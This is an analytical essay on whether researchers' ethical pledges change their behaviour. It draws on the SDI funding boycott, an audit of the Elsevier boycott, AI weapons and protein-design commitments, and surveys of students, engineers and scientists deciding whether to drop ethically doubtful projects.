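Broad ethical terms make it difficult for a promise to bind the person who makes it. For *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues interviewed six people at five companies that develop AI. All six said it was useful to take ethics into account, but that their development practices did not do so. One chief technology officer avoided the word "ethics" because everyone understands it in their own way. When the questions were more concrete, all five companies had concerns about whether their developers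 could see how their systems worked, and three had taken clear action. These interviews did not test a pledge, but they suggest that people can agree on a general aim without agreeing on what it requires.

Here are two invented pledges, one vague and one specific. The vague one reads, "I will develop AI responsibly and will not contribute to dangerous applications." The specific one reads, "From 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2029, I will not accept military funding. Every January I will publish a list of my funders, and my university will check it against its grant records." The table shows how each mechanism might work. Its entries are judgements based on the conditions above, and nobody has measured these effects.

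| Mechanism | Vague pledge | Specific pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Dissonance | Weak, because the signer can decide that her project isn't dangerous | Stronger, because it is hard to pretend that a military grant is something else |
| Changed self-image | Possible, and could affect many kinds of decision | Possible, but may affect only decisions about funding |
| Reputation | Weak, because colleagues may disagree about what counts as a breach | Stronger, because the university checks a public list |
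| Coordination | Weak, because signers can't tell who is complying | Possible, if enough of the people who could do the work sign |
| Reminders | No obvious moment for one | Before each grant application |
| Moral licensing | The signer may feel she has already done her part | The signer may feel free to do the same work with company money |

The specific pledge could bind its signer in more ways than the vague one, but it may bind her to the wrong thing. She could keep it while building a weapon for a private company, and break it by taking military money to design artificial limbs. The vague pledge covers the weapon, but nobody could prove she had broken it. Organisers could combine a broad aim with a short list of forbidden acts, and revise the list as the technology changes. Signers would need to renew their promise after each revision, because they can't reasonably be held to bans they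 didn't agree to.

None of these experiments was a randomised test of a pledge on AI researchers, although one may exist. Applying these results to AI research means generalising from swimmers, bank advisers and people playing games for money.

An experiment modelled on the Dutch study would be easier to run than one that randomly assigned the pledge. Organisers could take researchers who have already signed a specific pledge, send a random half a reminder before a grant deadline, and compare the two halves' grant records. If 20% of signers would otherwise break the pledge and the reminder reduced this to 10%, about 200 signers in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Like the Dutch study, this would measure the effect of a reminder, not of the original promise.

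## Research pledges and whether scientists kept them

Outside experiments, thousands of scientists have pledged to change how they work. From 1985, American physicists and engineers pledged to refuse money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, and from 2012 academics boycotted Elsevier, one of the largest publishers of scientific journals. AI researchers made similar promises about weapons in 2018 and about protein design in 2024. The Elsevier boycott is especially useful for judging whether scientists keep their pledges, because three psychologists later looked up what the signers had published.

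### The promise to refuse SDI money

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on scientists to develop a shield that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics nicknamed Star Wars, opened an office in autumn 1984 to fund research at universities and small businesses. Robert Krinsky reported in *Science and the Military* (1988), a special issue of the activist magazine *Science for the People*, that SDI funding for universities rose from $24 million in 1985 to $133 million in 1986, in 1982 dollars.

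In the summer of 1985, John Kogut and Michael Weissman at the University of Illinois and Lisbeth Gronlund and David Wright at Cornell University began asking colleagues to refuse funds from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (Thomsen, 2018), a case study for ethics classes, reprints their petition in full. The signers argued that nobody could build a defence reliable enough to protect the American population, and that a partial defence would speed up the arms race and endanger arms control treaties. They also said that famous universities would make the programme look respectable to Congress by taking part, and they feared that the military would classify university research once it succeeded. They promised neither to solicit nor to accept SDI funds, and hoped this would help persuade the public and Congress to reject the programme.

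The promise covers the source of the money, not the subject of the research, so a signer could study the same lasers with Air Force funding. Harrison Barrett, a physicist at the University of Arizona, told Steve Nadis of Science for the People that he could have refused SDI money and kept taking Air Force money for optical computing, which the military wanted. He chose to concentrate on medical imaging instead.

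In *Discursive Choices*, Slayton (2007) studied how the boycotters crossed the boundary between science and politics. She argues that their choice of language let them challenge the way universities worked with the military, but also constrained them by shaping their public identity to fit existing institutions.

The petition makes both technical and political claims. Physicists can say with authority whether a laser could destroy a missile, but they have less authority on how Soviet leaders would respond. Sheldon Glashow, a Nobel laureate at Harvard, told the magazine Physics Today in 1985 that physicists saw the idea of a foolproof shield as an insult to their scientific judgment more than to their morals. Combining the two arguments probably attracted more signers than either would have alone, but it also made it unclear when the promise would lapse. If engineers had later built a shield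 that worked, someone who signed for technical reasons might have felt free to take the money, while someone worried about the arms race would not have.

### Who signed, and whom the programme needed

By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge. According to Kogut, they included 57% of the faculty at the country's top 20 physics departments. In Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* (1986), Wright counted 59 physics departments where a majority had signed. Eight computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, including the prominent theorists Richard Karp and Manuel Blum, made the same promise in their own *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*.

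James Ionson, who ran SDI's university programme, told the Los Angeles Times that the pledge would have no impact because "the vast majority" of signers worked in disciplines "not germane" to SDI. Simon Worden, another SDI official, added that only a small percentage of engineers and technical specialists had signed, and that very little SDI research was basic.

Both men had an interest in belittling the boycott, but other evidence partly supports them. The head of electrical engineering at Cornell estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of his faculty, especially those working on microwaves, electronic devices and particle beams, had shown some interest in SDI contracts. Physics departments also include people who study galaxies, and the programme lost nothing when they refused its money. However, Ionson's reply applies less well to the Berkeley computer scientists, because SDI needed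 software to control its weapons.

The programme also had plenty of other applicants. In the first months of 1986 it received 3,000 unsolicited proposals for basic research and could fund only a tenth of them. The boycott could therefore have harmed the research only by lowering its quality, for instance if the best physicists refused and weaker ones replaced them. Nadis thinks this happened. To test this, researchers would need to compare the earlier work of SDI grant recipients with that of signers in the same specialities.

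Some researchers who took SDI money had little interest in missile defence. Charles's *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* describes J. R. Shealy, an electrical engineer at Cornell who used SDI to fund his research on growing semiconductor crystals. Physics Today reported in 1986 that the SDI office and the Pentagon were paying for a growing share of physics research even as more physicists signed the pledge. The signers could still have kept their promise, because all the money could have gone to people like Shealy who hadn't signed.

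A poll in the same article shows that scientists can oppose a programme and still support research on it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which was campaigning against space weapons, commissioned interviews with 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. Of these physicists, 54% considered SDI a step in the wrong direction, but 77% favoured basic laboratory research on it, so at least 31% held both views. A physicist in this group could accept an SDI grant for basic research without acting against their own opinion, so greater concern about the programme might not have changed what they worked on.

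### The cost of refusing

Some signers gave up nothing by keeping the pledge, but someone at a government or company laboratory could have lost their job. Physics Today explained that laboratory staff had little control over the source of their funding, so for some of them a pledge might amount to a promise to resign. Laboratory staff instead wrote a letter asking Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research, and around 2,100 people from more than 130 laboratories signed it. So the people closest to the work called on others to act, as the AI company employees did with "Pacing the Frontier" forty years later.

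Signing could be risky even for people who didn't want SDI money. Gary Marchant reports in Science for the People that the director of an Army construction laboratory at the University of Illinois ordered his staff to end all projects with scientists who opposed SDI. He withdrew the order after heavy criticism. In 1986 Donald Hicks, who was in charge of the Pentagon's research contracts, said that scientists were free to speak out but that he was also free not to give them money. The Pentagon said he was speaking hypothetically.

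These threats gave the researchers who relied most on military money the strongest reason not to sign. If they did not sign, most of the signers were people who could easily keep the pledge.

At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a threat to the biology department's budget seems to have helped reverse a refusal of Navy money. Jonathan King, a professor in the department, describes a meeting at which the faculty, who had not signed a pledge, voted against seeking the money for a new teaching programme. At a later meeting, the chairman said that the university's administration disliked the decision and that it would affect the department's next budget. The faculty then voted to apply. King, who opposed military funding of biology, thought the threat was important in changing the vote. It may not explain the whole change, because people who had missed the first meeting could attend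 the second.

Nadis also profiles ten scientists who "have said no", some of whom gave up good pay. David Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned from an SDI advisory panel that paid $1,000 a day because he thought nobody could build a trustworthy shield. Richard Ruquist, a physicist, left a well-paid job with a military contractor in 1987 after the government announced plans to deploy a system early.

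These refusals are poor evidence that the pledge worked. At least four of the ten researchers had refused or left military work before the pledge began to circulate. One of them, an MIT student called Sarah Tasker, quit her laser project in spring 1985, a few months before the pledge. None of the ten credits the pledge for their decision. The refusals do show that some researchers will drop a project when they are worried enough, but the worry came from their own calculations or from what they saw at work.

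To count how many signers broke the promise, an auditor would have to match the signatures with grant records from more than a hundred institutions. A few campuses took steps that would have helped. At Tufts University, the faculty voted to list all research projects in a monthly journal and mark those that involved SDI money, but by early 1988 the list had appeared in only one issue.

An auditor would also have to find out which signers had a realistic chance of receiving a grant. Suppose only 650 of the 6,500 signers did, and 200 of them took the money. Then 97% of all signers would have kept their promise, but 31% of those with a realistic chance of a grant would have broken it.

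### Ruina's objection

Jack Ruina had deep concerns about SDI, but thought scientists should not press their colleagues to boycott it. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* (1987), he argued that researchers rightly let their peers judge the quality of their work, but that universities suffer if those peers also judge whose cause is just and use social pressure to influence research for reasons other than academic merit.

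A pledge directly limits only the signer's freedom, but Ruina objects to the pressure that may come with it. At Illinois, 53 of the 73 physicists on the faculty had signed by the end of September 1985. A young professor among the other 20 might have wondered whether refusing to sign would count against her when colleagues voted on her promotion. Cornell's vice-president for research, Joseph Ballantyne, saw no real threat to people who wanted SDI money. Some opponents of SDI at Cornell had wanted to ban the research from campus, but they backed off. Ballantyne believed they had realised that political tests for research would set a dangerous precedent.

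Siekevitz replied in *SDI Threatens More Than Academic Freedom* that Ruina had noticed pressure from only one side. He argued that politicians had chosen to fund SDI over other research, so scientists were already under political pressure before anyone organised a boycott. He agreed that organised resistance was bad for universities but thought a nuclear war would be far worse for them.

Siekevitz's reply justifies the boycott only if it had some chance of reducing the risk of war. Ruina's objection is still a problem for anyone who wants a pledge to create a professional norm, because norms depend on the disapproval that Ruina feared. Organisers could reduce the harm by asking signers to keep the pledge out of decisions on grants, promotions and publications, but that would also remove the penalties most likely to influence someone who hadn't signed.

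### What the boycott changed

In October 1987 an SDI spokesman told Nadis that the boycott had "absolutely no impact". A year earlier the programme's director, James Abrahamson, said the opponents' campaign was "having a lot of impact", because it was winning over people whose support he wanted. Both could have been right, because the spokesman was talking about whether SDI had enough capable researchers and Abrahamson about whether scientists supported it.

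The organisers cared mainly about political support. Kogut claimed in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* that scientists had convinced many members of Congress, and Congress tried to cut $2 billion from the $5.7 billion that Reagan wanted for 1988. But the boycott was only one of several pieces of bad news for the programme. In March 1987, two senators reported that any defence ready soon would stop at most 16% of incoming Soviet warheads. In April, the American Physical Society concluded that it would take at least a decade of research just to learn whether lasers and similar weapons could work. A congressional aide told Nadis that he couldn't say how much of the fall in support was due to the boycott.

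There is little sign that the boycott drove SDI research off campus. The programme's funding for universities fell to $101 million in 1987, but that was still four times the 1985 figure. Political decisions about the budget could explain the fall as easily as a shortage of willing scientists.

In autumn 1987 biologists and chemists started a pledge against work on biological and chemical weapons, which attracted several hundred signatures in two months. Its sponsors said the SDI boycott had given them the idea. The American Mathematical Society went further and barred its representatives from seeking SDI money, though members could still accept it for their own research. Shulman reports in *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military* that about 7,000 members voted, nearly twice the usual number, and that 57% of those voting on the SDI resolution supported it. These events suggest that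 scientists became more familiar with the idea of refusing military money. That familiarity is necessary for a norm to form, but it doesn't show that scientists had come to expect each other to refuse.

### An audit of the Elsevier boycott

The Elsevier boycott, known as the Cost of Knowledge, began in 2012 after the mathematician Timothy Gowers criticised the publisher on his blog. Its supporters complained that Elsevier charged too much, sold journals in large bundles full of unwanted titles and tried to restrict the free exchange of information. Signers could promise not to publish in its journals, review papers for them or do editorial work for them. Nearly 16,000 people signed within about four years, and over 80% promised not to publish.

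Heyman, Moors and Storms (2016), in *On the Cost of Knowledge*, checked whether people kept that promise. They limited themselves to chemistry and psychology, which had about 500 signers each, because the work was so slow. For each person they built a list of publications from Google Scholar, ResearchGate, personal websites and similar sources. The results for the two fields combined were as follows:

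| What they found after the person signed | Share of signers |
|---|---|
| Published only with other publishers | 37% |
| Published at least once with Elsevier | 23% |
| No publications found | 19% |
| Could not identify the person | 21% |

The best-known figure, 38%, is the share of publishing signers who broke their promise not to publish with Elsevier (23 / (23 + 37)). It rightly excludes signers who published nothing, since they had no opportunity to break the promise. Of all signers, 29% in chemistry and 17% in psychology had published with Elsevier.

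Heyman and colleagues used the date a journal received an article to decide whether its author had already signed the pledge. When that date was missing, they did not count the article as a breach, even if a breach seemed fairly obvious. They ignored conference papers and could not see articles that Elsevier's journals had rejected or were still considering. The true share of signers who submitted something to Elsevier is therefore probably higher than they reported.

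A single Elsevier article in four years counted as a breach, however many papers the person published elsewhere, so researchers who published more were more likely to break the promise. If each paper had an independent 5% chance of going to Elsevier, someone with two papers would have about a 10% chance of breaking the promise, and someone with 20 would have a 64% chance. The 38% is a share of people, and the share of their papers that went to Elsevier could be much lower.

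Co-authorship also makes the figure hard to interpret. A doctoral student may run a study, choose the journal and list a signer as fourth of six authors. The signer could insist on another journal or take her name off the paper, but either would annoy her colleagues, and if she removed her name she would also lose credit for the work. Some signers had warned at the time of signing that they might not always get to choose the journal. In psychology and chemistry, the people in charge are usually listed first or last. The signers who published with Elsevier were in neither position 46% of the time in psychology and 65% in chemistry.

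Heyman and colleagues did not recalculate the breach rate for lead authors, so these figures are rough estimates. If these percentages describe people, about 9% of psychologists and 10% of chemists broke the promise as sole, first or last author. The difference between the fields would almost disappear, and the overall rate among publishing signers would fall from 38% to about 16%. If the percentages describe papers, the rate would probably be higher, because a signer with several Elsevier papers would count as breaking the promise if they led any one of them.

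Other breaches may have been accidental, since some authors may not have known that Elsevier owns Cell Press, which publishes *Cell* and *Neuron*. Some authors paid to make their articles free to read, which broke the wording of the boycott but arguably respected its purpose.

Even a perfect count of breaches would not show whether the pledge changed anyone's behaviour, because there was no comparison group. The signers' rate of 38% would suggest a considerable effect if 70% of similar chemists and psychologists who never signed had published with Elsevier over the same period, but no effect if only 38% had. Even that comparison could mislead, because people who already avoided Elsevier were probably more willing to sign.

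Most of the information needed for a better study is public. Researchers could look up the same signers' publications for the four years before they signed and do the same for colleagues in the same departments who never signed. If the share of papers going to Elsevier fell from 25% to 10% among signers and stayed at 25% among their colleagues, the pledge would be the most likely explanation. However, Gowers's blog post might have persuaded people to leave Elsevier whether or not they signed.

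Heyman and colleagues compare the boycott to a social dilemma, in which a signer may hope that others will abandon Elsevier while she keeps publishing in its prestigious journals. They estimate that about 5,000 researchers across all fields were clearly keeping the promise, a number they call "a drop in the ocean". The estimate depends on chemists and psychologists being typical of all signers, but mathematicians, whose colleague started the boycott, may have been more likely to keep the promise.

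The campaign did lead several academics to resign from editorial boards and Elsevier to drop its support for an American bill that would have restricted free access to research. Heyman and colleagues expected little more without help from institutions. They cite the Dutch universities' association, which asked journal editors to resign and soon reached an agreement with Elsevier on free access to articles by Dutch scientists. Universities that negotiate together can threaten to cancel subscriptions, which individual authors cannot do.

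### The 2018 weapons pledge

Signers of the Future of Life Institute's pledge on lethal autonomous weapons said they would hold themselves to a high standard until governments created laws, but the pledge doesn't name anyone to check whether they do.

Checking whether signers kept the pledge would be hard, partly because people disagree about which weapons it covers. A drone might pick its own targets but wait two seconds for a soldier to press "approve". An engineer who signed the pledge could work on its targeting software and say truthfully that a human makes the decision. If an army later removed the approval step with a software update, signers could disagree about whether she had broken her promise. She might say she never supported that use, while another signer might say she should have foreseen it.

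Journals name their authors, but military contractors often have to keep their projects secret, so an auditor could miss the most serious breaches. Organisations are easier to follow than individuals because governments publish many of their contracts. Google DeepMind signed the pledge as an organisation. Its parent company dropped its own policy against weapons work in 2025, but this did not in itself break DeepMind's promise.

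An audit should start with signers who could plausibly have worked on weapons, such as specialists in robotics, drones and computer vision. It should compare their jobs, patents and funding before and after 2018 with those of similar non-signers.

### The 2024 protein-design commitments

AI systems can now help design new proteins for medicines and vaccines, but someone might use the same systems to design a toxin. In March 2024, more than 90 scientists launched *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI for Protein Design*. These scientists were making promises about their own field, unlike most people who signed the weapons pledge.

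To make a protein designed on a computer, a laboratory normally orders DNA that encodes it. The signers made an unusually concrete promise to buy DNA only from companies that screen orders for dangerous sequences. An auditor could check this in an afternoon by comparing the suppliers on a laboratory's invoices with a list of companies that screen.

Most laboratories can probably keep this promise with little effort, because many of the large DNA suppliers already screened their orders before 2024. A signer could comply fully without changing suppliers. An audit should therefore cover purchases from the two years before March 2024 as well as those after, to avoid crediting the pledge with a practice the laboratory already followed.

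The signers also promised to refrain from research likely to cause overall harm or allow others to misuse their technology. This is the part that could affect which projects they choose, and it is much harder to check. The 1987 pledge by biologists and chemists had the same problem, because they promised not to "engage knowingly" in research that would further the development of chemical and biological weapons. A scientist who designs a better way to get proteins into lung cells may be thinking only of asthma, and can honestly say she did not knowingly help a weapons maker.

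A stricter pledge could require each signer to write down, before starting a project, how someone might misuse it and what would make her stop. An auditor would still have to rely on the signer's judgment of the risks, but could check whether she had considered them and whether she stopped when her own condition was met.

### Clarity, cost and visibility

The table compares the four pledges. Its entries are judgements, and they would vary from one signer to another.

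| Pledge | Is a breach easy to recognise? | What does keeping it cost? | Can outsiders see a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDI money | Yes | Nothing for many signers, but a major grant or a career change for some | Partly, through grant records and acknowledgements in papers |
| Elsevier | Usually, apart from co-authored papers and confusion over who owns a journal | Some prestigious publications, and arguments with co-authors | Yes for publishing, but rarely for anonymous reviewing |
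| Autonomous weapons | Often not | Nothing for most signers, but a lot for people and companies that could win military contracts | Rarely, because of secrecy |
| Protein design | Yes for DNA orders, but not for harmful research | Little for DNA orders, but perhaps a whole project for harmful research | Only with access to a laboratory's records |

Heyman and colleagues could check the Elsevier pledge without the signers' help, because breaking it leaves a public record with a name and a date. Few promises about research can be checked this way. Signers could make other pledges easier to check by publishing a yearly list of their funders or suppliers, but people who expect to break a pledge are unlikely to agree to this.

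The promises that are easiest to check have the least to do with which projects scientists choose. A chemist can keep to the Elsevier boycott and study what she would have studied anyway, and a protein designer can buy DNA from a careful supplier and still use it in a reckless project. The 38% figure is therefore evidence of how people treat a promise that inconveniences their careers, but it can't be used to estimate how many AI researchers would give up a project. Refusing SDI money came closer to a choice of project, because some of the research had no other funder.

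## From concern to the choice of a project

A researcher who fears that her project will do harm can drop it without signing a pledge. If she continues, her reasons may have little to do with how seriously she takes the risk. The project may pay better than her alternatives or be likely to lead to a paper at a leading conference. Her supervisor may have chosen it, her grant may cover only that subject, and her visa may depend on her job. She may also doubt that refusing would achieve anything, or believe that careful people should stay.

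### A simple model of switching

A researcher may prefer an ethically doubtful project to her best alternative after weighing pay, interest, career prospects and the trouble of moving. If working on the project also goes against her conscience or a promise, she switches when that objection is stronger than her preference.

Suppose 100 researchers work on doubtful projects, and each prefers their project to the best alternative by some amount from 0 to 10, spread evenly across the group. If unease from a pledge lowers each preference by 1 point, about ten researchers switch projects. The other 90 feel the same unease but stay, so all 100 could report in a survey that the pledge troubled them, even though only about ten switched.

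The number of researchers the pledge moves depends on how many were already close to leaving. If every advantage lay between 4 and 6, the same pledge would move nobody, and if 40 researchers had advantages below 1, it would move all 40. Money can have the same effect as the pledge. A fellowship in safety research worth 2 to each researcher would lower every advantage by 2, and together with the pledge it would move about 30 people instead of ten. An employer can also cancel out the pledge with a pay rise worth 1.

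A researcher's concern about contributing to harm can count for less if she doubts that refusing would make a difference. Suppose this concern would count for 4 against a project, but she thinks there is a 75% chance that someone else would do the same work in her place. If she cares only about the outcome, the 4 falls to 1. This doubt weakens a promise less, because she would still be breaking it even if ten other people were waiting to take her job.

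A researcher who thinks her presence makes a project safer has a moral reason to stay. Some safety researchers at leading AI companies say they work there because they take the risk seriously. Greater concern could therefore make one researcher resign and another more determined to stay. A survey might then find no link between concern and leaving, even though concern had influenced both decisions.

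### Students looking for a first job

People trained in computing ethics often first have to decide whom to work for when they look for their first job. In *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. Nearly all had attended universities that taught ethics in some form.

Respondents ranked what mattered to them in a job. Pay came first, with an average rank of 2.31, followed by professional development (3.26), work-life balance (3.38), location (3.47) and workplace culture (4.09). Ethical concerns came last of the six listed factors, at 5.01. Sixty-five percent of all respondents had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

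Ethics can rank low and still affect some decisions. A student might care more about pay when comparing two ordinary jobs and still refuse to build weapons at any salary. The study also had no group of students without ethics teaching, so it can't show that the teaching failed. Perhaps untrained students would have ranked ethics even lower.

The survey then checked for conflicts between respondents' concerns and where they had applied. If a student was worried about military uses of her work, for example, and had applied to a company with military contracts, the survey described the contracts and asked whether this changed her mind. Only 55% of these respondents said they were now less likely to apply for jobs there. Depending on the issue, between 50% and 83% already had some awareness of the examples, which means many had known about the problem when they applied. The 55% also reflects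 only stated intentions, given just after the survey had pointed out an inconsistency.

About a fifth of those who would not change their decision said the salary and prestige outweighed their concerns. A similar share said it would depend on their role or that they needed to find out more, and another fifth or so thought it was impossible to avoid such companies or gave another moral argument. Students also often argued that the company would hire someone else. Several Canadians wrote that they would be grateful for any job in computing. In the model, a student with no other offer would give up a very large advantage by turning the job down, so a pledge would have to weigh heavily on her to change her choice.

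Forty-eight percent of respondents were unconcerned about military use of their work, and a few said it would be an honour to serve their country this way. An ethics course that taught these students to follow their consciences would not steer them away from working on weapons.

Abdalla and colleagues conclude that students underestimate how much their peers care. For example, 22% of students were strongly concerned about working for a company that invades people's privacy, but only 1% thought their field was strongly concerned. This comparison is misleading if, as it seems, respondents had to choose a single view for the whole field. Someone who knew that 22% of her peers were strongly concerned would still be right not to choose strong concern as the typical view. Michael and colleagues avoided this problem by asking NLP researchers to guess percentages.

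The sample was small and consisted of people who answered emails or posts on university forums. There are also reports of students turning down offers on ethical grounds, but Sarder and Fiesler (2022) point out that it is unclear how common this is or what motivates them.

### What engineers did about their concerns

Working engineers have often had to make such choices with their salary at stake. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 software engineers about ethical concerns with software they had been asked to work on, and interviewed 21 of them. They recruited people who had such concerns, so their results don't measure how common concerns or refusals are. The most common concern was military use, which 17 respondents mentioned.

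Many of these engineers did act. Some turned down jobs, moved to another project or resigned. One had to build a system for getting past spam filters and deliberately built it badly. Another told his manager that he would rather be fired than rush out a hospital software update that might endanger patients, and management reconsidered whether it needed the update. But when an engineer objected to a feature that would have wrongly denied people insurance, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned.

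Their accounts help explain why equally concerned people behave differently. One interviewee had received life insurance money after his father's death and no longer needed his salary. Another explained that Indians on H-1B visas, which tie skilled foreign workers in the United States to an employer, may have to find a new job very quickly or leave the country, so they take whatever is available. Raising a concern can also damage a person's reputation. After one interviewee did so in the aid sector, a director told him that the sector was small and his career in it was more or less over.

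Experience can also make it hard to leave a field. An engineer who made simulations for training soldiers wanted to leave the industry, but found that his experience appealed mostly to companies doing the same thing. If this is typical, ethically doubtful work becomes harder to leave with each year someone spends on it, and a pledge would move more people at the start of their careers than later.

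Only one interviewee worked for one of the largest technology companies at the time. Staff at leading AI companies may have more to lose by resigning, because their pay is high, but they may also have more savings and find it easier to get another job. The study can't show which matters more.

### What academic researchers did

Academics have more freedom than most employees to choose what they study. For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American research universities. Half were professors and half were doctoral students or postdocs, and nine worked mainly in AI or related areas. They all said researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work, yet none did so proactively. Ten said they did not spend enough time on it, and another four said they spent none.

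Concern seemed to have more effect once something had gone wrong. Eighteen of the 20 had seen their research have unintended consequences, and 13 of them described how this had affected later decisions. Five consulted experts, three adjusted a current project, three found a new direction for their research, and three ended a project or abandoned an idea (one person did two of these). One researcher changed topics after Reddit users commenting on a video of her project raised something she had not thought of.

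These figures give some support to the idea that concern can change projects, but they rely on what researchers remembered in 30-to-45-minute interviews. The consequences also varied greatly in seriousness. In one case, users of a content-sharing app merely found some of the content inappropriate. Pledges usually address harms that have not happened yet, and these researchers seldom acted on such harms.

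Pressure to publish was one reason. A machine-learning professor said he didn't want to stop and think about consequences because he wanted to keep going and get results. Funding also mattered. A doctoral student had worked on a computer vision project that made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people, and accepted this because it was more or less what the funder was paying for.

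A supervisor's concern can stop a project before it starts. One doctoral student had proposed an idea that his supervisor rejected because people might misuse it. But several students relied on their supervisors to spot such problems, while some professors assumed that ethics courses had prepared the students to do it. If both happen in the same laboratory, nobody checks whether a project could be misused.

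Do and colleagues also found a hint that training can help. A professor described a student who used what they had learned in an ethics class to point out significant problems that the professor had overlooked in a research project. It isn't clear from the account whether the project changed.

### Life scientists and the fear of misuse

Biologists have long worried about dual-use research, which is meant to do good but which someone could misuse, for example to make a weapon. National Academies' *Results of the Survey* describes a study that the US National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science published in 2009. They invited 10,000 life scientists to complete a questionnaire, and 1,570 (15.7%) did.

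The survey asked whether respondents had changed how they conducted or managed research because they feared someone might use it for bioterrorism. It listed nine possible changes, three of which are clearly project choices: deciding against a project or experiment, not seeking funding for one, and leaving an area of research. The others were avoiding certain collaborators, saying less about one's research, and changing or withholding papers and conference talks. A single total for all nine would therefore exaggerate how many people changed what they studied.

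FAS's *NAS-AAAS Dual-Use Research Survey Results Released* reports that some respondents had changed their research or experiments even without guidelines or government restrictions. Most members of the committee in charge of the survey were surprised by how many had done so. The survey is some of the best evidence that worry about misuse can affect what scientists work on.

The survey is still weak evidence of how often this happens, because scientists who had changed their research may have been more willing to reply, and nobody checked what respondents said. A quarter of respondents said they had at some time worked with "select agents", the dangerous microbes and toxins that the US government regulates. This suggests that the sample was unusual, since the committee calculated that fewer than 10% of American life scientists could legally do such work at the time. Some respondents had done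 it before the rules existed, and others may not have known what was on the list, but the committee also thought that people with relevant experience might have been more willing to answer.

On average, respondents saw a 28% chance that dual-use research would help someone commit an act of bioterrorism within five years, and those who did such research gave almost the same answer as the rest. This suggests that worried scientists were not leaving dual-use research in large numbers, since the people still doing it should then have been less worried than their colleagues. However, doing the research might make people more aware of its dangers, which could hide the effect of worried colleagues leaving.

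Rules may change which projects scientists choose more reliably than worry does. The National Academies cite an earlier survey in which all 28 respondents had dropped at least one project involving select agents because of new security regulations. Such rules make a project more troublesome even for a scientist who sees no danger in it. The survey was small, though, and may have attracted mainly people with complaints about the regulations.

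Dropping research out of concern is not always an improvement. In *Survey samples life scientists' views on 'dual use' research and bioterrorism* (2009), the committee's chair warned that some scientists might be overreacting by breaking off collaborations and keeping foreigners out of their laboratories. A worried biologist might also abandon a vaccine that would have saved many more lives than its misuse could have taken.

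### The price of a new subject

Changing topics is difficult even for scientists who have no ethical concerns about their work. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used data from the US National Institutes of Health to estimate how scientists respond when a funder offers money for particular topics. He found that getting them to work on even slightly different topics takes a substantial amount of funding.

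A working version of the paper estimated that moving a scientist's direction by one standard deviation would require four times as much funding, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). Myers considered a change of that size small in practice. The figures imply that the scientist started with about $330,000 a year.

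Biomedical scientists may find it harder to change subjects than AI researchers, many of whom need only computers and data. One professor told Do and colleagues that people in AI can start a project and have a paper written within three months. But a specialist who moves to a new part of AI still has to learn its literature and compete with people who already know it. Myers also studied how scientists respond to money, so his estimates suggest how large the advantage of staying with a familiar subject can be, but not how many people would give it up on principle.

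Funders could reduce this advantage by paying people to retrain. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, wrote that major science funders provide hardly any money explicitly for changing direction, because they expect scientists to use grants to produce results. Retraining grants might be useful in AI, because Gates's interviewees mentioned needing to learn more as one of the obstacles. They need not be wasteful either, since Myers found that the extra cost of directing research towards particular topics may be more than offset because more productive scientists apply for the money.

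### When someone else takes the work

Suppose 20 people decline a project, the employer replaces 15 of them, and eight of the 20 move to safety research. The project loses five people, and safety research gains eight. The number of refusals therefore overstates the loss to the project, but refusing can still add people to safety research even when employers replace most of those who decline.

Those eight may not all be a gain for safety research, because some may take jobs that other capable people would have filled. If all eight do, the field has no more people than it would have had without them. It gains most when it has money to hire but too few applicants. Some of the 15 replacements might also have come from safety research. If three did, the net gain would fall from eight to five.

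The project may lose more than the work of five people. If each of the 15 replacements arrives six months late, the project also loses seven and a half person-years of work. And if the replacements are only 80% as productive as the people who refused, all 15 together do the work of 12 of those who refused.

Supply and demand give a rough estimate of how many people an employer will replace when some refuse a kind of work at any salary. The employer has to offer more to attract others, and may decide to hire fewer. Let *S* be the percentage by which a 1% rise in pay increases the number of other people willing to do the job, and *D* the percentage by which it reduces the number the employer wants. The workforce falls by the number of refusals multiplied by *D* / (*S* + *D*). With *S* = 3 and *D* = 1, 20 refusals reduce the workforce by five. A rich company that will pay almost anything has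 a low *D* and replaces nearly everyone, unless the people who refuse have such rare skills that *S* is low too.

The engineers in the study by Widder and colleagues reported mixed results from refusing or leaving projects. One turned down a contract and the company hired someone else, which made him wish he had accepted and done a bad job. A contractor heard that his client had cancelled the project after he resigned. Another interviewee had been the only serious software developer on his team, and couldn't imagine that his colleagues had managed to deploy the product without him. People who leave often have to guess what happened next, as he did, and they may overestimate how much their leaving mattered.

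Widder and colleagues also mention Palantir, a data-analysis company whose chief executive said that some of his favourite employees had left over its work for US immigration authorities. The contract continued. A company with many engineers can survive departures that would end a small project.

### Who remains on the team

Even if an employer replaces everyone who leaves, the replacements may be less careful. For example, a team of ten might have four cautious members who each have a 20% chance of noticing a dangerous fault before release, and six others who each have a 5% chance. If they notice faults independently, there is about a 70% chance that at least one will spot it. If the four cautious members leave and the employer replaces them with people like the other six, the chance falls to about 40%.

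Frances Haugen, the former product manager who disclosed internal research on Facebook's effects on mental health, described a similar danger. In a remark that Sarder and Fiesler quote, she said that Facebook's trouble hiring people left projects understaffed, which led to scandals that made hiring even harder. If she was right, refusing to work for a company can make its products worse without closing it down.

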